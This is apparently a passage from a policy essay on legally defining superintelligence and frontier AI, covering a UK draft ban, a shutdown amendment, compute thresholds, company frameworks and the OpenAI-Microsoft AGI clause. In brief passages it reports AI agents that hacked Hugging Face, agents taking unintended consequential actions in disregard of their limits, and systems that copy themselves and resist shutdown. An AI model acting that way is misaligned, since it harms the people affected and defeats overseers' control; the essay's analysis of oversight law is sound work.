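The draft applies only where a substantial part of the work happens in the UK, although anyone who directs that work can be liable too. It would cover research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters but not research that OpenAI carries out entirely in California.

AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development, according to a letter by the government's AI Security Institute. The prime minister read from the letter at a parliamentary hearing on 30 November. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of the hearing.

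Whether section 14 makes such work a crime depends on the meaning of "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. Using an agent to write the code for a researcher's experiment is probably legal, but letting one choose and run its own experiments overnight probably isn't.

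A company could stay within the law by having someone approve each batch of experiments in advance, even if that person approved fifty plans in a minute without reading them. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but it has no similar wording for automated research.

Some much more ordinary research also comes close to what the draft prohibits. Engineers have long used software that searches automatically for good training settings. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that found faster code for training Google's Gemini models and a small improvement to the design of a Google AI chip. The draft's list of automated research includes optimising AI systems and designing the hardware they run on. DeepMind could argue that people chose the goals and that AlphaEvolve did not do a "substantial" part of the research. That argument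 might well succeed, but "substantial" is a vague word, and DeepMind's staff would be relying on it to avoid prison.

The draft has no exemption for safety research. Agents that design new safety tests would be doing automated AI research, because the list includes evaluation methods. Testers who build a better harness to bring out a model's full hacking ability are deliberately trying to improve its performance at a listed skill. The offences bind the Crown, so on a literal reading they apply to the AI Security Institute. The draft lets official inspectors operate and test AI systems, but it doesn't protect other researchers who do the same. This looks like an oversight, and one extra clause would fix it.

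The recklessness offence may have the widest reach. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. At that rate, a leading model can complete tasks about five times as long as one from a year earlier could. Almost any expert would call that a meaningful increase, if the model can do the tasks independently. Anyone who trained a new leading model in Britain would therefore face a presumption of substantial risk, and would have to rely on having acted as a reasonable developer would.

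The draft is much milder than the American ban in one respect. It punishes people for improving a precursor skill, but not for possessing a system that has one. A company could still sell its existing model, and a student could keep a copy on a laptop, unless the model met the definition in section 3.

### The "kill switch" amendment

Sobel had already proposed another law with ControlAI's help. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI says this could be the first legal definition of the term.

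The phrase appears only in a list of possible causes of emergencies, which ministers would have to report on every six months. The list mentions systems with those three abilities, "including" ones that people describe as superintelligent, so superintelligence is an example of the category being defined. Removing the phrase might change the reports, but it would not change the shutdown power.

The minister can use the shutdown power only if there are reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped cause a breach or failure in an important computer network, and that this poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe loss of life. The system's general ability is irrelevant, so even a crude program spreading through hospital networks could trigger the power.

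Basing the definition on an event avoids nearly all the difficulties of measuring ability, because the minister can point to something that has already gone wrong. But it can't prevent the first breach. The amendment also covers only AI available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. OpenAI was still testing the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If an unreleased model escaped from a British laboratory in the same way, the minister might have no power to shut it down.

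ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones took up the idea in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net". The government rejected it. In a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a spokesperson said that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences built in the United States.

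This objection is about where the law applies, and no definition can resolve it. It is just as strong against Sobel's bill, which is meant to address it by requiring the government to seek a worldwide ban.

### Thresholds in a company's safety framework

AI companies were already sorting their own models by dangerous abilities before Sobel's bill. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. These areas overlap heavily with the British precursors.

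The framework sets two levels in each area. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is much more specific than "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom".

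Levels also solve the problem of the mediocre hacking program. Under the framework, an improvement in hacking has no consequences until the model can do something specific, such as carry out a whole attack by itself on a reasonably well-defended target. The British draft would let ministers set thresholds for skills, but crossing one would only be evidence that an improvement was material.

However, the framework's third area, self-improvement, again relies on a comparison with humans. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The weapons threshold depends on how much a model helps a person with only basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. Both comparisons specify which humans are involved and are much narrower than "most cognitive tasks". Testers would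 still need a human baseline, so defining AI by harm reduces the need to compare it with people but doesn't remove it.

A company's framework is a commitment that the company can change. Its thresholds are useful to legislators mainly because engineers have already tried to apply the wording.

### The four systems again

| System | Superintelligent under section 3? | Could improving it be a crime under the UK draft? |
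|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose model of late 2026 | Nobody has shown that it is | Yes, if a listed skill improves materially |
| Program that can only play Go | No | No, if it only gets better at Go |
| Small model distilled from a large one | Less likely than the large model | Yes, if distillation passes on a listed skill |
| Large team of agents | The most likely of the four | Yes, and letting the team choose AI experiments could be a crime as well |

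The Go program is not covered because Go harms nobody, but a program that can only break into the computers that run power stations would be. The average adult would outperform this program at nearly everything, so it would not meet either American comparison with humans. Yet it might be superintelligent under section 3 if it could black out the country and the police and intelligence services couldn't stop it. Even if it fell short of that, deliberately training it would be an offence under section 7.

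The draft is stricter on the distilled model than a rule about training compute would be. Distillation may not create any ability that the large model lacked, but it makes the small model much better at hacking than it was before, and the draft's test is based on improvement in the system.

The draft also covers teams of AI agents better, because it defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. That definition can describe a thousand cooperating agents as easily as one. If a company made its team better at hacking by adding more agents, that could count as a material improvement even if the underlying model had not changed.

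### Proof, missing abilities and useful skills

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticizes proposals to ban any AI that might lead to human extinction. It argues that a rule identifying the banned AI only by its outcome cannot apply until the damage is done, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

Section 3 partly avoids this, because it concerns what a system can do rather than what it has done. A court could in principle apply it before a system causes harm, but the evidence would be very hard to get, because no government will let an AI try to disable its army as a test. Testers would have to infer the answer from simulated networks and war games, and defence experts would dispute the inference, so the first convincing proof might well be an actual attack. By Schuett's standards, the definition does badly on both precision and practicability.

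The essay recommends banning precursors instead, and takes nuclear controls as its model. These controls use measurable thresholds, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile's ability to carry 500 kg for 300 km. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the figures come from inspection standards and export controls rather than outright bans, and many countries lawfully hold far more than 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, but they have no comparable way to measure skill at manipulating people.

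The essay's own examples of AI thresholds include autonomous replication and systematic deception. The British draft requires ministers to list four skills, which cover deception only where it leads people into harmful acts and leave out replication altogether. These gaps show how easily a list can miss something. The omission of replication is surprising, given Sobel's speech about systems that copy themselves and resist being shut down. Narayan describes incidents in the summer of 2026 in which agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. The incidents were alarming as much for the agents' disregard for their limits as for their skill, and a list of skills does not capture that disregard. The Prime Minister's Office set out the government's position on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Its core principle was that humans must always keep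 control of AI systems, which none of the four skills measures directly.

Ministers could add skills to the list with Parliament's approval, which makes the law more flexible. But somebody has to notice the new skill first, and approval takes time. Until the skill is listed, the only protection is section 3, which has problems of proof.

Dangerous and useful skills also overlap, which is a harder problem because better drafting can reduce the overlap but not remove it. The skill of acquiring money includes running any business that earns enough to buy services. An agent that could manage a profitable vending machine without supervision would arguably have a precursor skill, and a company that deliberately trained it to run the machine better might be committing a crime. The dangerous-technology skill covers vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm, which could include a delivery van.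 The useful and harmful versions of hacking are nearly the same skill, since a programmer has to find a flaw to fix it.

Supporters of precursor bans can reply that a country doesn't need to settle what superintelligence is before it bans the steps that might lead there. Two officials could disagree about whether a model could defeat the police and still agree, from the company's records, that its agents had been choosing their own experiments. This reply is convincing for automated research, which leaves logs and which a company can choose not to do. It is much weaker for skills, which vary by degree and tend to improve whenever a model gets better at ordinary work.

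Even for automated research, the ban would rest on a prediction. The AI Security Institute's letter calls it "highly uncertain" how far AI can go in building better AI. If progress soon stalls without human researchers, section 14 would have stopped a great deal of useful work for nothing, but if it continues, waiting for a system that clearly met section 3 would have been a terrible mistake. To allow for both possibilities, a drafter might keep the ban on research that no person directs but use the companies' idea of levels for the skills. An AI that was better at managing vending machines would then stay legal, but one that could attack a power station by itself would not.

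## Training compute and rival models as the yardstick

Laws on advanced AI usually measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than whether the model could attack a power station or outperform a lawyer. Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

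California's law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" more than the threshold amount of compute, so a company can work out its duties from its training plan. An inspector can later check the figure against records of which chips ran and for how long.

### Six operations per parameter per token

A common rule of thumb for language models is:

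$$C \approx 6ND$$

- $C$ is the training compute, in operations.
- $N$ is the number of parameters.
- $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text, counting repeats.

To predict one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

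$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

The larger model is just above $10^{26}$, the usual American threshold, and the smaller one is just below $10^{25}$, the European Union's main threshold. A small change in the number of training tokens would move either model across its threshold. Stopping at 16 trillion tokens would reduce the larger model's total to $9.6 \times 10^{25}$, and continuing to 17 trillion would raise the smaller model's total to $1.02 \times 10^{25}$.

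$N$ should include only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Many large models use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below both thresholds.

An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work. Together the chips perform $8 \times 10^{18}$ useful operations per second, so they pass $10^{26}$ operations after about 145 days. If this method and the formula give very different answers, one of the company's figures is probably wrong.

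### What each threshold triggers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the $10^{26}$ figure into American policy by requiring developers to report on models above it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, note that the order's reporting rules applied to systems more advanced than any that existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the figure.

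| Law or bill | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About $10^{23}$, for models that generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above $10^{25}$ | Notifying the European Commission, testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft |
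| California's SB 53 | Above $10^{26}$ | A public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework as well |
| New York's RAISE Act, large developers | The same as for large developers in California | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| S. 2938 (not law) | Above $10^{26}$ | Federal testing before release |

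California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, and the act takes effect in January 2027. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the state laws' definition of a frontier model.

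Both European thresholds allow exceptions. Commission guidelines treat the lower one, $10^{23}$, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but the Act also requires generality, so a chess program trained with more compute than that would not qualify. Above the higher one, a model is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" the Act is concerned with, but its developer can argue that it doesn't.

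Models that fall between the main European and American compute thresholds are classified differently in the two places. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations is a systemic-risk model under EU law but not a frontier model under California law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that such disagreements over scope may look small but have often held up legislation.

The revenue threshold can also exclude important developers. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address objections to the bill. The threshold protects small companies, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the world's most powerful model without counting as a large developer, so it would not have to publish a safety framework.

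The laws also differ on companies that adapt somebody else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a free model whose training took $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and trains it a little further on medical records. California's definition excludes the start-up because it covers only developers that used the threshold amount of computing power themselves. S. 2938, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, includes anyone who "owns" or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, so the start-up would have to join the federal testing programme.

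### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed scope of the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, using the frontier-oversight part of the Great American AI Act.

The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers "foundation models", which learn from broad data, produce general output and adapt to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than $10^{26}$ operations. The bill then sorts developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years:

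| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Public reports on new models, and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

Sorting developers by spending improves on California's rule, because spending better reflects what a laboratory can build. But a developer must meet both tests to count as large, so a laboratory with no revenue still avoids the framework and the audit.

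Trahan released a revised version in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

The sponsors of the other two proposals have described their targets in phrases that give developers no number to check. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and said in a press release carried by Targeted News Service that it would oversee "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the SAFE AI Act would create safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence".

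MONITOR and SAFE AI need a clear scope more than FRONTIER does because their requirements are heavier. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside companies. SAFE AI would also let the government's AI testing centre make companies limit the growth of their models' capabilities or the "inputs" to developing them. Training compute is one such input, so the government could restrict it directly rather than only use it to choose which models to regulate.

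24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that another draft, a bill written by Anthropic, would treat models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as frontier models. The investor David Sacks objected that this threshold would eventually include most of Silicon Valley.

A rough calculation supports part of his objection. If the chips in the earlier example cost $2 an hour each to rent, $10^{25}$ operations would cost about $14 million, which a successful start-up could afford, and $10^{26}$ would cost about $140 million. But a drafter could keep the lower compute threshold for large companies and protect start-ups by adding a spending test like FRONTIER's.

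### What a count of operations misses

Distillation is the clearest way for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model trains it partly on text written by the trillion-parameter one, the smaller model still needs only about a thirteenth as much training compute as the larger one.

The EU AI Act partly addresses this by counting the compute used to generate training data. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the larger model writes 1 trillion of the tokens, that adds $2 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{12} = 2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The smaller model's total rises to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, just above the European threshold but still far below the American one. A stricter law could also add the compute used to train the larger model, but it would then cover every small model trained on a leading model's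 text, however little the small model had learned.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with distillation more directly. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That threshold would exclude a student's experiment, but also a copy that worked well and cost less to distill.

None of the thresholds counts the compute a system uses after training, which is another gap. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup depended heavily on how much it reasoned, although its training compute never changed. A team of agents can use even more compute. If a thousand agents running on the trillion-parameter model each write 10 million tokens, they use about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is only about one six-thousandth of the model's training compute.

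Better training methods slowly weaken any fixed threshold. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations using only $10^{25}$ after about 27 months. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering equally able models, but falling hardware prices create pressure to raise it, since more small companies can afford to cross it. The July version of FRONTIER would allow its regulator to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

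Narrow systems can also be dangerous even when trained with little compute. A model trained on DNA sequences might help someone design a virus and be useless for anything else. Biden's order therefore set a much lower threshold, $10^{23}$ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The state laws have no such threshold. Because they cover only models designed for general output, they would probably not cover a specialised biology model even if its training used $10^{27}$ operations.

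The thresholds give these results for the four example systems:

| System | EU systemic-risk tier | SB 53, RAISE Act and July FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose model of late 2026 | Almost certainly included | Almost certainly included | Almost certainly included |
| Program that can only play Go | Not included | Not included | Included only if its training used more than $10^{26}$ operations |
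| Small distilled model ($9 \times 10^{24}$ operations) | Included only if generating its training data adds enough compute | Probably not included | Not included |
| Large team of agents | Depends on the underlying model | Depends on the underlying model | Depends on the underlying model |

We can use a compute threshold to classify the leading model sensibly without having to decide whether it outperforms people. The threshold is least useful for a team of agents, because a thousand agents running on a small model could be more capable than one agent running on a large model, but only the large model would exceed the threshold.

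S. 2938 treats the Go program differently because the bill doesn't require generality. A Go program is unlikely to need that much training, but a weather model or a system for designing materials might.

### The "high-performance computer" that became a desktop

The American export limits on computers in the 1990s had a similar problem. They were meant to keep powerful computers out of foreign weapons programmes, and they used a computer's theoretical speed as a proxy for its military value. But ordinary computers soon reached the restricted speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, by saying that the US government classed it as a supercomputer.

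Officials raised the limit repeatedly, and by 2002 it stood at 190 billion theoretical operations per second, nearly a thousand times its starting level. Each increase exempted machines already on sale in shops, but the next generation of chips soon made the new limit too low.

Buyers could also connect several permitted computers to make one faster than the limit, a second problem that revisions could not solve. Congress's auditors criticised the controls for this in 2000. Teams of agents create much the same problem for AI laws.

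Training a leading model still takes a huge number of chips in a few places, so it is much easier to find than a computer sold in a shop, which may go anywhere. A threshold for training compute may therefore work better than the export limits did, but it will still need regular revision.

### Judging a model by its rivals

For its 2023 summit, the UK government used a relative definition of frontier AI, which compares a model with the best ones of the day instead of setting fixed numbers. This definition replaces the humans $H$ in the template for "outperforms humans" with the best existing AI, but leaves open which tasks count and how many of them the system must match.

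Nobody has to update the definition with a new number, because the standard rises whenever a company builds a better model. It also draws attention to systems whose abilities nobody has seen before. This made it a reasonable choice for a summit about emerging risks.

The main flaw in measuring a model against its rivals is that a dangerous model stops qualifying once a better one appears. Suppose a model released in January can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and in June a rival releases a much stronger model. The January model no longer matches the frontier, so it would fall outside the law, even though it is as dangerous as before. It may even be a greater threat by then, because more people may have copies.

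Real models fall behind just as quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from second place to 61st on Epoch's index in about a year, although its abilities had not declined.

A relative standard also makes it hard for a company to know its legal position. Leading laboratories keep their strongest models private, so a smaller company may not know what the most advanced systems can do. If only public models count toward the standard, a laboratory could change its rivals' legal duties by choosing when to release its own models.

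The EU AI Act combines this approach with a compute threshold. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has them. As the best models improve, a developer whose model is only slightly above the threshold should find it easier to argue that the model lacks these capabilities. That helps small companies, but it also brings back the problem of the dangerous January model.

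One solution is for a law to cover any model that matches the best models available on 1 January 2026 on a published set of tests. As models improved, the law would cover more of them without dropping any, and testers would not need to recruit people for a human baseline. A regulator would have to keep working copies of the reference models, since companies often withdraw old ones. Legislators would still need to update the standard, because it would eventually cover cheap models that everyone had become used to. But a late update would leave the law covering too many models rather than exempting dangerous ones.

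### Using the threshold as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using training compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve closer examination. The developer's obligations after that should depend on the results. Many objections to training compute assume that it has to identify dangerous models, which is more than this proposal requires.

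California's experience supports this view. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold and the same weakness. The bills differed mainly in what the threshold triggered, and a crude threshold is easier to accept if it leads to a published report. State legislators had moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

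The July version of FRONTIER also uses compute and money as a filter to determine which developers need a safety framework. Those developers must then assess whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 40 are above the compute threshold. Ten of the 1,000 are dangerous, eight above the threshold and two below it. By examining only the 40 large models, testers could find up to eight of the ten dangerous ones. The developers of the other 32 large models lose some time and money. Examining so many fewer models is worth this loss, but nobody examines the two dangerous models below the threshold.

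The filter argument is therefore a strong answer to the complaint that a compute threshold includes harmless models, but it does little to address the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous ones. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other measures a law could use, including benchmark results, revenue and the number of users. A second filter based on benchmarks could pick out a small model that did unusually well on tests of hacking or biology, whatever its training compute. The argument also fails if crossing the threshold leads straight to a ban, because the 32 harmless models would then be illegal too.

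## Who decides that the line has been crossed

Even a compute threshold, the most mechanical definition in use, needs someone to count the operations and someone else to check the count. A definition based on ability requires much more judgment, because the person applying it also has to decide which tasks, humans and test conditions it refers to. If that person stands to gain or lose money from the answer, who applies the definition can matter more than how it is worded.

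### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, who owned what in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the term "AGI". When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) traces the wording from that announcement onward in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

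By 2023 OpenAI had said publicly that its non-profit board would determine when it had attained AGI, as its charter defines the term. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the statement. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover a system that qualified.

The board was therefore judging its own organisation's product, and declaring it AGI would have freed OpenAI from its biggest investor's claims. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this as possible leverage over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

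The contract apparently used a very different test. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The documents described a 2023 agreement under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the agreement. If the report is right, OpenAI had two definitions of AGI at the same time, one based on outperforming humans at work and one based on profit.

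The two tests could easily give different results. A system might do most jobs better than people but earn little profit because it had five equally good rivals. A narrower product, such as a program that only designs drugs, might earn $100 billion without being general. The profit test made some sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once there was enough money to repay it, but it works badly as a definition of AGI. Someone also had to judge whether the test was met, since "able to generate" requires a forecast of future profits.

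In October 2025 the companies changed the judge. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced another set of terms:

| Right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
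| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's models to developers through Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The panel could reject a declaration, but it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. That was a reasonable safeguard for Microsoft because OpenAI stood to save money by declaring early, though it would have been useless against a company that wanted to delay.

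The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the panel was an improvement on the board's "huge conflict of interest", but asked who was on it and how it would define something that the companies themselves could not. OpenAI named neither the members nor the test they would use in its announcement. In February 2026, Microsoft published a joint statement confirming that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but the statement did not include the definition either.

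The April terms appear to have ended the clause. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read as the end of any link to AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told reporters that the term "AGI" no longer had a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The companies have not explained publicly why they dropped the link or what became of the panel.

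### An announcement that nobody had to check

Brockman made that remark on 3 September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide. Six months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, and the payments to Microsoft would have been at stake. By September no contract depended on the answer, so no one had to rule on Brockman's opinion.

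Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It compares Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, some of which Astra had never been given, and finds that no test is generally accepted.

The comparison also raised the question of which model's achievements count. OpenAI had just announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof. Astra had only formalised and checked it, so a judge ruling on Astra could not simply credit Astra with the discovery.

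Gary Marcus accused Huang of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". But critics can also choose a convenient test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI, then argued from ten different requirements he had used in a bet, some of which look closer to superintelligence. Marcus has no product to sell, which is an advantage in a judge, but he has a long public record of doubting such claims, and financial independence doesn't guarantee an open mind.

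### DAF-AGI: a procedure for judging the claims

In June 2026 J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher at a Mexican university, proposed a way to examine such claims without adding yet another definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls it DAF-AGI, for Definitional Alignment Framework. It rates a definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Testability: could competent people run a test and agree on the result?
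- Generality: does the definition require breadth across fields that the claimant can't choose afterwards?
- Autonomy: is it clear whether the system must act on its own? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- Comparison: does the definition specify which humans, or what other standard, the system must match?
- Stability: can people still compare old results with new ones after someone revises the test?

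A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains or loses from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the result, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones does not score the audit or add up the ratings, because a high total could hide the fact that a well-built test belongs to a company with a financial stake in the result.

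He then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to try the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family of definitions | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
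| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Levels (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of gaps such as memory |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, given low scores on new puzzles |

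A sixth position, that AGI is too bound up with people's values for any single definition, gives no verdict.

The claim holds under only one family of definitions, which also has the worst ratings. Aguilera Briones argues that the claim takes its "well-educated adult" from the demanding mental-abilities definition but uses the easier rule of counting tasks won. He doesn't conclude that the claim is false. Someone who defends it by calling the stricter definitions unreasonable is arguing about which definition should have authority, and should do so openly.

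That diagnosis is useful, but the pattern in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because one author chose and grouped the definitions and did all the scoring. He also wrote the claim and the only definition it satisfies, which he assembled from phrases in common use because no single organisation had proposed it in that form. He acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings.

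Another scorer could defend a different rating in at least two cases. The mental-abilities definition is rated "high" for testability, although two graders could reach different totals. OpenAI's charter explicitly requires a "highly autonomous" system but is rated only "partial" for autonomy, because it sets no condition that a judge could verify.

The verdicts have also become dated. The claim failed under the learning-efficiency family partly because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a set of secret puzzles. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on the next benchmark in the series with an adapted harness, though ARC Prize does not accept that as proof of AGI. ARC Prize may well be right, but this means the people who wrote the test are deciding what passing it means, and the audit records facts of this kind.

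The audit is the stronger half of DAF-AGI because it relies on facts that others can look up. Applied to the AGI clause, it shows that the 2025 terms moved part of the certification to outsiders but left the contract private, and the public could neither read its definition nor appeal. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate when the arrangement stopped suiting them, but Aguilera Briones worries more about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere and have no say in revising them. He discloses that his own research programme would benefit if governments took up the idea.

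### The power to change a definition

Laws on AI need revision, and whoever can revise a law's definition can change whether a system meets it without testing the system again. S. 2938, the UK bill and the EU AI Act give this power to different people. The table also includes President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which lets an intelligence chief decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

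| Text | Who can extend its coverage? | Whose agreement do they need? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The energy secretary, by proposing a new definition of "advanced" AI | Congress, through a resolution that becomes law |
| UK draft, skills and research goals | The home secretary, by adding to a list | Both Houses of Parliament |
| UK draft, resources such as computing power | The home secretary, by adding to a list | Nobody's in advance, but Parliament can object |
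| EU AI Act, thresholds | The European Commission | Nobody's in advance, but the European Parliament or the member governments can object |
| EU AI Act, a single model | The European Commission | Nobody's |
| US executive order | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Nobody's, after consulting other security officials |

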